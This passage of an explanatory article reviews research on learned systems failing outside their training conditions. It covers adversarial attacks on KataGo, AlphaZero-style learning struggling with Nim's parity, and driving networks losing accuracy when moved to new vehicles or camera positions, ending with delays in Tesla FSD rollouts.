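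The previously known vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, so this shared design might have caused the weakness. The transformer's losses are evidence against that explanation. With enough search, it played at the level of top human players but had the same weakness. It lost 2.5% of its games even to the original attacker, which had never played a transformer. Tseng and colleagues conclude that either self-play or deep learning more generally is the likely cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. In this case, the attacker had used several times as much computing power as the transformer, which had trained only briefly.

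They also found an attack that beats the December 2023 version without a cyclic group. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but far fewer when it searched more.

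All these results come from networks no newer than May 2024, which predate KataGo's transformer-based networks. The new design may have helped, because Tseng and colleagues cite a test in which a network combining convolutional and transformer layers performed better in cyclic positions. But that network was still vulnerable, and their own transformer lost badly, so we shouldn't assume that the newer networks are safe.

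### What the losses say about ordinary play

An attacker's win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo makes such mistakes in ordinary games, because the attacker steers every game towards a kind of position that rarely arises in them. Professionals and amateurs had trained with KataGo and used it to analyse their games for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The attacks also reveal little about how many other gaps exist, because an attacker that has found one reliable way to win gains little by finding another.

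The losses show that KataGo had not learned a correct general rule for when a group is safe, only something that gives nearly the same answers for the groups that usually appear in self-play. In this sense, a legal position in ordinary Go can be out-of-distribution. KataGo's vast number of training games did not prevent this, because both sides played the same way and nothing in training led either side to build rings and attack them.

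The defences are evidence against the more hopeful version of the coverage argument. Practice closed each gap, as that argument predicts, but it didn't carry over well to slightly different rings, which is closer to what Chollet would expect. Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, so a way of producing attacks with less computing would allow a much better test of this idea.

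It is also hard to say whether people have similar gaps. They easily avoid this trap, but nobody can keep a human player's strategy fixed and train a program against that player until it finds a weakness.

### A problem from 1713

Go programs also failed on the 120th problem in Igo Hatsuyoron, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Huge groups fight each other with no margin for error, and a subtle early choice can matter a hundred moves later. In his post for Jane Street, Wu writes that, as far as he knew, all earlier programs almost completely failed to understand the problem, including KataGo after its main training run. The shapes are very unusual, and the fights require more precision than the programs' general knowledge could provide.

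Wu then trained KataGo on the problem for a week. He kept ordinary games in the mix and started the rest from the problem, mostly from positions along lines that human analysts had explored. He gave KataGo no information about which moves those analysts preferred. For each starting position, he set komi to make the game even by KataGo's estimate, so that a single point could decide the result.

KataGo learned to detect when one extra empty point next to a group would change the outcome of a fight. It rediscovered most of the surprising moves people had found, including one of the strangest, which appeared only in the last few days of training. It also suggested three new moves. The best human line gave Black a win by three points, but KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two. It still misjudged some lines and sometimes needed tens of thousands of simulations to find the right move.

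So neither the network's design nor the way it receives the board had prevented it from learning the position. But learning this one problem took a week on 28 graphics processors, while KataGo had learned the whole game of Go from scratch in 19 days on about the same hardware. The starting positions also helped it a lot with exploration. Wu describes the experiment as informal and leaves open whether KataGo could have learned the problem from its first position alone, and whether there is a more general way to fix such weaknesses than training on one problem at a time.

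### Nim and its exact solution

AlphaZero's learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go with few changes. Nim is a useful test of whether it also works for other board games, because Nim is very simple and mathematicians have known the perfect strategy for more than a century. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the right move, write each pile in binary and check whether each column contains an odd or an even number of ones. With piles of 3, 4 and 5:

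| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row has a 1 wherever the column has an odd number of ones. This row, read as a binary number, is the nim-sum, which is 2 here. The player to move can win whenever the nim-sum isn't 0, by making a move that brings it to 0. Here the only such move is to reduce the pile of 3 to 1, which removes the single 1 in the twos column. The opponent's next move will make at least one column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. An empty board has a nim-sum of 0, so the first player eventually takes the last counter.

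In *Impartial Games* (2022, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim. They trained separate networks for games with five, six and seven piles. The five-pile game started with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-pile game added a pile of 11, and the seven-pile game added piles of 11 and 13. During training and testing, the search ran between 50 and 100 simulations per move.

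| Piles | Possible positions | Network correctly predicts win or loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90 |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60 |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50 |

Zhou and Riis treat 50% accuracy as random guessing, which makes the 90% look better than it is. The player to move loses only when the nim-sum is 0, and in the five-pile game that is true of just 384 of the 3,840 positions. A program that always predicted a win for the player to move would therefore also be right 90% of the time. With seven piles, it would be right about 94% of the time. Unless Zhou and Riis balanced their samples, a network with accuracy near 50% did far worse than that program would.

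The network's choice of moves is better evidence. The move it rated most probable was right much more often than a random one with five piles, but hardly more often with seven. At the start of the five-pile game, it gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. In a later position, with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest pile, but the network gave 97.4% to taking eight. It did correctly evaluate taking eight as a losing move. However, it gave the winning move such a low probability that when Zhou and Riis ran the search for over four million simulations, about nine of them tried that move.

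At the start of the seven-pile game, the network gave nearly the same probability to every move and evaluated every resulting position as about even. Three moves win, and after four million simulations, about 1% of the search had gone to each of two of them. The paper also lists taking seven from the pile of nine as a winning move, but this is a mistake, because a player must take three from that pile to make the nim-sum zero.

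### Champions and experts

Although the seven-pile network played little better than chance in most positions, its Elo rating rose during training and then levelled off. Zhou and Riis explain this by distinguishing two kinds of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, often by steering the game towards familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in every position that could legally arise.

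Their most extreme example is a game with one pile of two counters and a hundred piles of one. The first player wins by taking the whole pile of two. After that, every turn removes exactly one counter, so neither player can change the result. A program could become a champion by memorising that one move, but to be an expert it would have to determine whether the number of remaining piles is odd or even in any position someone gives it.

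Elo ratings don't fully establish that a program is a champion. The Nim ratings come from games against earlier versions of the same program, so they measure its improvement over those versions and don't show whether it could beat a perfect player. By the strict definition, KataGo is not a champion, because Wang and colleagues' attacker beats it from an empty board. In chess and Go, where nobody knows the perfect strategy, a program can seem to be a champion until someone finds an opponent that beats it.

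### Why parity is hard to learn

The parity of a string of binary digits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the parity, so if one digit is hidden, the others give no clue to the answer. In Go, by contrast, someone who can see most of the board usually has a fair idea of who is ahead. A network normally learns by picking up such partial clues and gradually combining them, but with parity it finds none until it has nearly the whole rule.

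Self-play makes this harder. Early in training both sides play badly, so the side with a winning position often loses, and the network learns to rate that position as lost. In chess, a network can still learn from many slightly unreliable results that an extra queen is good. But in earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong answers in training left a network guessing the parity of moderately long strings. A network that guesses also guides the search poorly, which leads to more bad games and more wrong answers.

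Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments with the five-pile game. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables that stored a separate entry for each position and left the rest of the program unchanged. The tables' top-rated move was right about twice as often as the network's. This suggests that self-play and search can produce good enough training data for a small game, and that the network had trouble learning from it. But the tables were no better than the network at predicting who would win. This counts somewhat against their explanation, since that prediction also depends on the nim-sum.

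In the second experiment, they gave each player separate piles. Parity then no longer matters, and the best strategy is to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves first. The same network learned this within ten rounds of training. The result fits their explanation, but the new game is also much simpler overall, because taking one counter is always right.

The network's design may also have contributed. It processed the piles as a sequence, although their order doesn't matter in Nim. It also received each counter as a separate 1, so it had to work out the binary digits of each pile's size before it could compare them. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that a network better suited to the game might do better, and they don't claim to have shown that the method can never master Nim. But they point to theoretical results suggesting that parity would remain hard for other standard designs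 when the input is long.

In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis says that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle". The university adds that the findings don't diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

### From Nim to other games

Nim is an impartial game: both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess and Go are partisan, because each player has their own pieces or stones. By a known theorem, every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim pile of some size, as long as the player who makes the last move wins. Zhou and Riis conclude that the difficulty extends to impartial games in general.

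The theorem alone doesn't establish this. Parity matters in Nim because a player must combine several independent piles, and not every impartial game splits into independent parts. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero-style learning in Chomp, another impartial game, and Connect Four, a partisan one. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it together with everything below and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses. The remaining squares always form one connected shape, so Chomp can help separate difficulties with impartial games from the specific problem of combining piles.

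Parity occasionally matters in chess too, mostly in endgames where a player would prefer not to move. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero a pawn endgame that works like a small game of Nim. Its network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and only 20.7% to the winning move. But the network correctly evaluated the position after the winning move, and the search corrected the choice after looking at just three positions. Parity usually matters only in a small part of a chess game, and the search can often correct the network's mistake, whereas nearly every move in a large game of Nim depends on parity.

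## Driving models moved to another car in simulation and on recorded data

The effect of turning the steering wheel depends on the car's mass, length and suspension, whereas a move in chess, Go or Nim changes the board exactly as the rules prescribe. The same street can also look different from another car, because the cameras are mounted on the car. If driving software performs worse in a new car, the cause may be the changed camera view or the way the car responds, and these need different fixes.

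### From sensors to steering

In an end-to-end driving system, one network turns sensor data into a planned path. Developers train the whole network together, whereas older systems pass information through separate modules that detect objects, predict their movements and plan the path. The path is usually a series of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at set times over the next few seconds. Waypoints further apart mean a higher speed.

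A controller then turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. A common type, the PID controller, computes each command from the current error *e*, such as the difference between the planned speed and the actual speed:

command = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂ ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*

Engineers choose the three constants to suit a particular car. Constants that make a small car turn smoothly may make a truck turn too late.

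A new vehicle can therefore cause three problems. The camera images may change, the best path may change (a long truck has to swing wider at a corner), and the controller may stop following the path accurately.

### One network in 58 vehicles

In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) measured the loss in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They started with TransFuser++, an existing network that uses camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements). It had learned to drive only one car, a Lincoln MKZ sedan.

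CARLA's standard measure is the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction:

driving score = route completed (%) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8. Repeated mistakes lower the score sharply. Two collisions with vehicles reduce it from 100 to 36 on a fully completed route. A serious accident or getting stuck ends the run, which lowers the percentage of the route completed.

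TransFuser++ scored 80.27 in the Lincoln. Oh and Park then ran it unchanged in other vehicles and compared it with their own system, MVAdapt, and with two adapters based on earlier methods for controlling robots with different bodies.

| System | Score on 27 vehicles | Route completed (%) | Score on 31 unseen vehicles | Route completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, unchanged | 19.31 | 46.85 | 28.77 | 54.23 |
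| URMA-style adapter | 33.25 | 46.63 | 24.39 | 46.83 |
| BodyTransformer-style adapter | 36.92 | 58.86 | 23.21 | 51.06 |
| MVAdapt | 78.21 | 96.62 | 63.02 | 96.77 |

MVAdapt leaves the part of TransFuser++ that interprets the scene unchanged. It adds a small network that encodes the vehicle's physical properties: its dimensions, mass, centre of mass, wheelbase, wheel radius, gears, maximum engine speed and torque curve (how hard the engine pulls at each speed). An attention layer uses this encoding to weight each feature of the scene, and a decoder produces eight waypoints. Oh and Park trained these additions on about a million frames of CARLA's rule-based autopilot driving the 27 vehicles, using only drives without accidents. The training reduced the distance between MVAdapt's waypoints and the path the autopilot took.

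Nobody trained a specialist model for each vehicle, so the exact transfer gap is unknown. Judging by MVAdapt's scores, the unchanged network fell about 59 points short of what was possible on the 27 vehicles and at least 34 points short on the 31 unseen ones. Most of the drop from 80 therefore can't be due to the other vehicles being harder to drive.

In some failures, the adapter misjudged the car's size. In a Tesla Cybertruck, the URMA-style adapter misjudged a right turn, and another car blocked its way. In a Mini Cooper, the BodyTransformer-style adapter took a right turn along a path suited to a medium-sized car, turned too far and got stuck on the kerb 15% of the way through the route. MVAdapt completed both routes.

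### Where the improvement came from

Unlike the unchanged TransFuser++ network, MVAdapt received each vehicle's physical properties as input, and it trained on 27 vehicles rather than one. The two adapters had the same advantages but scored far lower than MVAdapt. They also did worse than the unchanged network on the unseen vehicles, so training on more vehicles with their properties as input was not enough to guarantee an improvement.

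Oh and Park also removed parts of MVAdapt and tested the resulting versions on a set of routes in one simulated town. The full system scored 82.47 and TransFuser++ scored 25.4. A version that appended the physical properties to the scene features scored 32.1, and one that kept the attention layer without the physics encoder scored 28.9. Surprisingly, the two components add so little separately and more than 50 points together. It is also unclear from the description whether the last version still received the raw properties. A more direct test would give the full system false properties, such as a Mini's dimensions when it is driving a truck, and measure how much worse it drives.

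The unchanged network scored higher on the 31 unseen vehicles than on the other 27. "Unseen" refers to MVAdapt's training, and the unchanged network had trained only on a Lincoln, so nearly every vehicle in both groups was new to it. The unseen group also mixes vehicles that Oh and Park held out with vehicles whose physical properties they drew at random, within ranges chosen to keep the driving realistic. Some of the randomly generated vehicles may have been closer to the Lincoln than those in CARLA's catalogue are, but this is a guess because Oh and Park published only averages for each group. If the unseen group was easier, MVAdapt's fall from 78 to 63 understates how much of its skill failed to extend to new vehicles.

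The fall came entirely from infractions, since MVAdapt completed about 97% of its routes in both groups. Infractions also explain its low score in the hardest case, the Carla Cola Truck, a huge vehicle that Oh and Park deliberately left out of training. MVAdapt finished every route in the truck but scored only 30.37, roughly what it would score if it hit two or three vehicles on each route. After they fine-tuned it on about 37,000 frames of the truck being driven, which they put at about 3% of the full training data, its score rose to 61.90, equivalent to roughly one collision per route.

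A little further training doubled MVAdapt's score in the truck, so much of what it had already learned must have been useful there. But its new score of 62 is still well below its average on the vehicles it originally trained on. Oh and Park don't report how it drove those vehicles after the fine-tuning, so it may have lost some skill with them, as KataGo's 9x9 network did on 19x19 boards.

### The controller and the cameras in the same test

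Every vehicle in these tests used the same PID controller with fixed settings. If those settings suited the Lincoln better than the other vehicles, they could have caused part of the loss. Oh and Park did not test the unchanged network with a controller retuned for each vehicle.

MVAdapt's results limit how much of the loss the controller can explain. MVAdapt changed only the waypoints and averaged 78 on the 27 vehicles with the same controller, so that controller could follow a suitable path in most of them. MVAdapt was trained on the paths the autopilot drove, without using the PID controller, so it had no direct way to learn to compensate for the controller's errors. Retuning the controller might still have recovered a good part of the loss, because an engineer can correct a car that runs wide on bends either by planning a tighter path or by making the controller steer harder. Running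 all 58 vehicles again with the old waypoints and a retuned controller would show how much of the loss retuning recovers.

Oh and Park describe the visual task as unchanged, but they don't say where the cameras and lidar were mounted on the other vehicles. If the sensors moved with the bodywork, the network received images and lidar data from new positions, and some of the drop in performance came from the changed view. The original scene network still provided enough information for good driving, but MVAdapt could have learned to correct for a moved camera because it was given each vehicle's dimensions.

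Some of the vehicles had randomly drawn physical properties. If Oh and Park changed only properties such as mass and torque on these vehicles, and left the body and sensors alone, any drop in performance would come from how the car responds to the controls. Separate scores for these vehicles would be more informative than the combined average.

### How a moved camera distorts distance

A camera image doesn't contain distance directly, so a network has to learn to estimate it. One good clue is how far below the horizon something touches the road. For a level camera on a flat road, the distance to that point is

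*d* = *fh* / *y*

where *h* is the camera's height, *y* is how many pixels below the horizon the point appears, and *f* is the focal length in pixels. A network that has only ever seen the road from one height can learn a fixed relation between *y* and *d*, and this relation becomes wrong when the camera moves.

Suppose the camera was 1.6 metres above the road in training and is 1.1 metres above it in the new car. A car 20 metres ahead now touches the road closer to the horizon in the image, where a car 29 metres ahead used to. Tilting the camera can have a larger effect. If it stays at 1.6 metres but points two degrees further down, the car 20 metres ahead appears where one at 36 metres used to. A wider-angle lens has a shorter focal length, and reducing the focal length by a fifth makes everything look 25% further away.

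Many networks also receive each camera's position and angle as input, so they could correct for these changes. Whether they do depends on how the network uses those inputs. The camera experiments below moved or turned the cameras but did not change the lens.

*Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer, 2023) was one of the first careful tests. Bird's eye view segmentation networks turn camera images into a labelled map of the surroundings as seen from above. Researchers score the map by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by their combined area. Klinghoffer used test data from the CARLA simulator and changed only the cameras between versions, with ten different sideways angles, ten pitches, ten heights and five combinations of pitch and height. Lowering the cameras' pitch by 10 degrees reduced the IoU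 of a network called Cross View Transformers by 17%. The paper's remedy recovered on average 14.7% of the lost IoU.

### SUV cameras and small-car cameras

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) made an even more controlled comparison, partly at Mercedes-Benz, in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*. In CARLA, they fitted one vehicle with two sets of six cameras that recorded simultaneously. One set was placed as on an SUV. The other was placed as on a subcompact car, with all cameras 50 centimetres lower, the front and rear cameras 90 centimetres closer together and the left and right cameras 20 centimetres closer together. The streets, weather, traffic and lenses were identical, so only the camera positions could cause a difference in results.

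The researchers trained six object detectors, networks that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there.

| Detector | Trained and tested on SUV view | Trained on SUV view, tested on low view | Trained and tested on low view |
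|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 63.3 | 50.8 | 61.1 |
| BEVFormer-S | 59.5 | 48.8 | 56.6 |
| DETR3D | 51.6 | 29.7 | 46.1 |
| BEVDet | 44.2 | 29.4 | 41.9 |
| PETR | 46.8 | 14.9 | 43.6 |
| StreamPETR | 57.5 | 17.3 | 52.7 |

The last two columns show the transfer gap directly because there is a specialist for the low view. StreamPETR's score fell by 40.2 points when its cameras moved. The low view is harder because nearby cars hide more of the street, which accounts for 4.8 points of the drop. The other 35.4 points are the transfer gap. Moving detectors in the opposite direction, from the small car to the SUV, caused similar losses. The average gap over both directions was 19.6 points.

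The detectors also located objects less accurately. With the low cameras, their average position error was 34 centimetres larger than that of detectors trained on that view. For StreamPETR, the error doubled from 61 to 122 centimetres.

StreamPETR was among the most accurate detectors on the camera view used in training, so accuracy on that view is a poor guide to how well a detector will work after the cameras move. Embacher and colleagues attribute the differences between detectors to their design. BEVFormer uses a fixed grid of points around the car. It calculates where each point appears in the images from the camera's known position, then uses the image information there. When the camera moves, the calculation changes but the grid stays the same. PETR and StreamPETR instead attach a code for 3D position to each part of the image and learn to use these codes. Every code in training came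 from one arrangement of cameras, and the networks seem to have become specialized to it.

The researchers also tried to recover the lost performance by building a 3D model of each recorded SUV scene and rendering training images from the small car's camera positions. Detectors trained on these images had an average gap of 7.8 points on the low view, compared with 18.5 for those trained on the original SUV images. StreamPETR recovered 27.5 of the 35.4 points it had lost. BEVDet gained just 0.1, probably because it performed poorly with rendered images of any kind. It scored only 24.6 when trained on renderings of the SUV view and tested on ordinary images from the same view.

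### Planning a path from the wrong viewpoint

A detector that misplaces a car by a metre doesn't necessarily cause a bad driving decision. In *VR-Drive*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested the planned path directly. In one scene, traffic has stopped at a signal. An end-to-end system called DiffusionDrive detects the surrounding cars and plans a safe path when its cameras are in their normal position, but when the cameras are lower, it fails to detect those cars and plans a path into the one ahead.

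Cho and colleagues built VR-Drive, which trains on many viewpoints although the recordings contain only one. It estimates the depth of each pixel and represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs in 3D. It then renders that scene from randomly chosen camera positions and trains detection and planning on either the real or the rendered images. Where the rendered images are poor, the network is trained to match its features from the new view to those from the real one. Training also mixes stored information from different viewpoints so that the network learns to describe an object the same way wherever the camera is.

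In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same benefit without extra viewpoints. They started with World4Drive, another end-to-end system, and added information from DA3, a large network already trained to estimate depth in many kinds of images. They used Cho and colleagues' test, which renders recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset as they would look from moved cameras. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path.

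| System | Original view | Pitch −10° | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | Moved 1 m along the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| World4Drive with DA3 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 6.61 |

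World4Drive had the smallest error of these systems on the original view but by far the largest after two of the camera moves. VR-Drive's error never rose above 0.72 metres, and its planned paths led to a collision 0.06% of the time on the original view and at most 0.14% after the moves. With the cameras a metre higher, DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.81%.

Small differences in the table mean little, because a planner can do well on recorded drives by assuming that the car will continue roughly as it is going. A simple network called AD-MLP receives the car's current motion but no images, so it couldn't drive safely, yet its error of 0.29 metres was lower than that of every system in the table. On recorded drives, the car also doesn't follow the planned path, so one bad decision can't lead to another, as it can in CARLA. Errors of five to seven metres are still serious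 despite these limits of the test.

DA3 helped World4Drive with changes in height but barely helped when the cameras moved along the car. Hashimoto and colleagues suspected that the cause was how World4Drive encodes position. For each pixel, the system uses the estimated depth and the camera's position to calculate a point in space, then adds a code for that point to the image features. When the cameras moved, the calculated points should still have been correct, but each part of the image was now paired with codes that had rarely or never appeared there in training.

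To check this, they kept the images from the moved cameras but calculated the codes as though the cameras were still in their old positions. The error fell from 6.61 metres to 0.51, almost exactly the error on the original view, and the collision rate fell from 5.21% to 0.29%. Making this change for only the four side cameras reduced the error to 1.30 metres.

Repairing the input alone therefore restored nearly all of the performance, which suggests that the model failed because its input was badly encoded, not because it lacked skill. The images were still rendered from a new viewpoint, so neither the viewpoint nor rendering flaws can have caused much of the failure. The codes caused it, as they probably did for PETR and StreamPETR. More accurate depth doesn't fix the problem, since replacing World4Drive's depth estimates with DA3's, without DA3's other features, raised the error from 1.06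 to 4.58 metres when the cameras were a metre higher.

VR-Drive's approach fits the coverage explanation better, because it trains the network on other viewpoints. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that such training may not help much beyond the range of viewpoints it covers. But in their comparison, this training did better than adding 3D knowledge to a system trained on one viewpoint.

### German cars and American cars

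A detector can also learn patterns in local traffic that don't hold elsewhere. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar-based detectors on five collections of recorded driving and tested each on the other four. A detector trained on KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, had an average precision of 11.9 on nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The same kind of detector had an average precision of 85.3 when trained on Waymo's data.

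The KITTI detector found most American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup about five metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about four metres. The test counted a car as detected only if the predicted box and the true box had an IoU of more than 0.7, measured by volume. If a correctly centred box is 20% too small in length and 10% too small in both width and height, its IoU is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65, so the car counts as missed. When Wang and colleagues tested detectors on KITTI with the threshold lowered to 0.4, those trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

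They then tried several ways to correct the sizes.

| Change to the KITTI detector | Average precision on Waymo |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Add the average size difference to every predicted box | 16.2 |
| Fine-tune on KITTI scenes with the cars enlarged to the American average | 53.3 |
| Fine-tune on 10 labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| Replace each predicted size with the true size | 77.1 |

The last row helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical fix, because a car on the road can't look up the true sizes. It shows that car size alone accounts for 65 of the 73 points between the KITTI detector and the one trained on Waymo, although the two collections also differ in lidar equipment, weather and time of day. Simply enlarging every box worked badly because the detector already made its boxes somewhat larger for larger cars, so the correction often went too far.

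Size mattered less for some other pairs of datasets. A detector trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI had an average precision of 13.4, which rose to 63.9 with the true sizes. A detector trained on KITTI reached 82.5. The nuScenes lidar had half as many beams as KITTI's, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

Some of this bias is unavoidable. A lidar scanner behind a car measures mainly the car's back, so the detector has to estimate the length from the cars in its training data. A person who had only seen small German cars might also underestimate the length of an American pickup from behind. The detector recovered most of the difference with ten labelled scenes, so it needed very little new information about the cars on American roads.

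## What companies change when driving software goes into a new vehicle

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues could fit one simulated car with two sets of cameras and keep everything else the same. Companies that put driving software into real vehicles usually change several things at once, and they publish launch dates, release notes and claims about their own products rather than controlled tests. The dates are easy to check, but a late launch doesn't necessarily mean that the software drove the new vehicle badly, because a delay has at least four possible causes.

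Engineers may need to retrain the network on data from the new vehicle or retune the controller. Either change suggests that some part of the old software didn't suit the vehicle. Safety tests, permits and work on other products can also delay the move to a new vehicle, even when the old software works perfectly.

### The Cybertruck's ten-month wait

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while a person watches the road. Tesla delivered its first Cybertruck pickups on 30 November 2023 (Hull, 2023, *Tesla begins delivering its new Cybertruck*), but they came without FSD. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised it for June 2024, and its head of driving software, Ashok Elluswamy, later said September, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Finally Giving FSD to the Cybertruck In September*. A few owners received an early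 version at the end of September (InsideEVs, 2024).

Quartz reports that Cybertruck owners could buy FSD but couldn't activate it until Tesla had adapted it to the truck's design. Model 3 and Model Y buyers didn't have to wait. Electrek's *Tesla has finally enabled FSD on (some) Cybertrucks* (2024) explains that those cars resembled earlier Teslas in size, sensors and controls, so the software needed few changes.

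The Cybertruck also steers with its rear wheels, which Musk gave as a reason for its late updates, according to the news site TeslaMagz. The rear wheels turn the opposite way to the front wheels at low speed, which tightens the turn, and the same way at high speed. For a wheelbase *L*, a front-wheel angle δ₁ and a rear-wheel angle δ₂ (positive when the rear wheels turn the opposite way), the turning radius is roughly

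*R* = *L* / (tan δ₁ + tan δ₂)

A truck with a 3.6-metre wheelbase and its front wheels turned 10 degrees has a turning radius of about 20 metres if its rear wheels are fixed. Turning the rear wheels three degrees the opposite way reduces the radius to 16 metres, while turning them three degrees the same way increases it to 29. A controller that assumed fixed rear wheels would therefore turn the truck too sharply in a car park, where the rear wheels turn the opposite way, and too gently on a fast road, where they turn the same way.

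Engineers could correct this in the controller without retraining the network. But the truck's size also affects which paths are safe, and its cameras sit in different places. According to TParts' *Tesla FSD v14.1 Update*, Musk's explanation was that the network had trained on cars that steer with their front wheels and had to learn the truck from scratch. TParts sells car parts and is paraphrasing Musk, so this is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

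The Cybertruck's update was delayed again a year later. Tesla began releasing FSD version 14.1 on 7 October 2025, but not for any Cybertruck. An experienced tester who owned both a Model Y and a Cybertruck received the update only on the Model Y, according to Ali (2025) in *Tesla AI Chief gives tentative timeline for Cybertruck FSD v14 rollout*. Elluswamy expected the truck's version by the end of the month. After Tesla missed that date, he said it was aiming for the following weekend, according to Teslarati's *Tesla shares updated timeframe for Cybertruck FSD V14 release*. Ali reported that version 14.1.7 went to the Cybertruck and Tesla's other recent models together, so this delay seems to have lasted weeks rather than months.

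Some features also arrived later on the truck. Briefly's *Tesla Cybertruck gets Full Self-Driving v14 release date, sort of* reports that earlier releases lacked automatic reversing and self-parking, and attributes the late updates to extra training and validation for the truck's size and steering. In Tesla North's *Tesla Cybertruck to Gain Full FSD Capabilities with V14* (2025), Elluswamy confirmed that version 14 would include the full set of features. Reversing and parking leave little room for error and happen at the speeds where the rear wheels tighten a turn, so problems with control or the truck's dimensions would probably appear there first. That could explain the delay, but it is only an inference, and Tesla may simply have developed those features for its best-selling cars first.

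Ali also writes that version 13 drove the Cybertruck worse than other Teslas because of the truck's large and unusual shape. This is plausible, since Oh and Park's network drove much worse in simulation when it was moved to other vehicles, but Ali gives no measurements.

### New computers and cameras in familiar cars

Tesla has also changed the cameras and computer in cars whose bodies stayed much the same. Its third generation of driving hardware is called HW3, and the fourth is HW4 or AI4. In August 2023, Musk said that software for HW4 would lag at least another six months behind HW3 because Tesla had to focus on making FSD work well on HW3 (Electrek, 2023). Torque News instead attributed the lag to the new cameras, which it said would force Tesla to retrain the software from scratch.

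Within days, however, FSD was running on some HW4 cars, so Tesla had either nearly finished adapting the software or needed much less retraining than Torque News thought. InsideEVs reported temporary limits, including a top speed of 85 miles per hour and no access to the shortest following distance, which look like precautions during testing. Drive Tesla Canada (2023) reported that HW4 cars also lacked automatic parking and Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner.

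By January 2025 the order had reversed, and Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's latest software worked only on HW4. The older computer, HW3, has too little memory to run the full network. Tesla's solution was distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the behaviour of a large one. Early descriptions put the small network, "v14 Lite", at about 15% of the original's size, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's two defunct flagship models are getting a big upgrade* (2026). The smaller network could therefore make driving worse on HW3 even if the cameras and the car made no difference.

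The release of v14 Lite is a useful comparison because the cars had the same computer, HW3, and only the car models differed. Model 3 and Model Y cars began receiving it in late June 2026, while older Model S and Model X cars were still waiting in early September. Teslarati infers that only model-specific tests remained. When a journalist asked Elluswamy about the delay, he said he thought the update had gone out the week before. His reply doesn't suggest a difficult retraining problem, and Tesla had little commercial reason to hurry with old versions of two discontinued models.

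Tesla announced version 15 on 21 November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that the release notes describe a single vision encoder (the part of a network that turns camera images into internal features) for customers' cars, Tesla's Robotaxi service and its humanoid robot, Optimus. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* (2026), Elluswamy has said that the Model Y Robotaxis and the Cybercab, a vehicle built as a robotaxi, run the same software. By 22 November, however, independent trackers had logged the customer version only on Model Ys with AI4. Version 15 also has a mode for using FSD with a bike rack attached, since an accessory can change a car's length and block its sensors.

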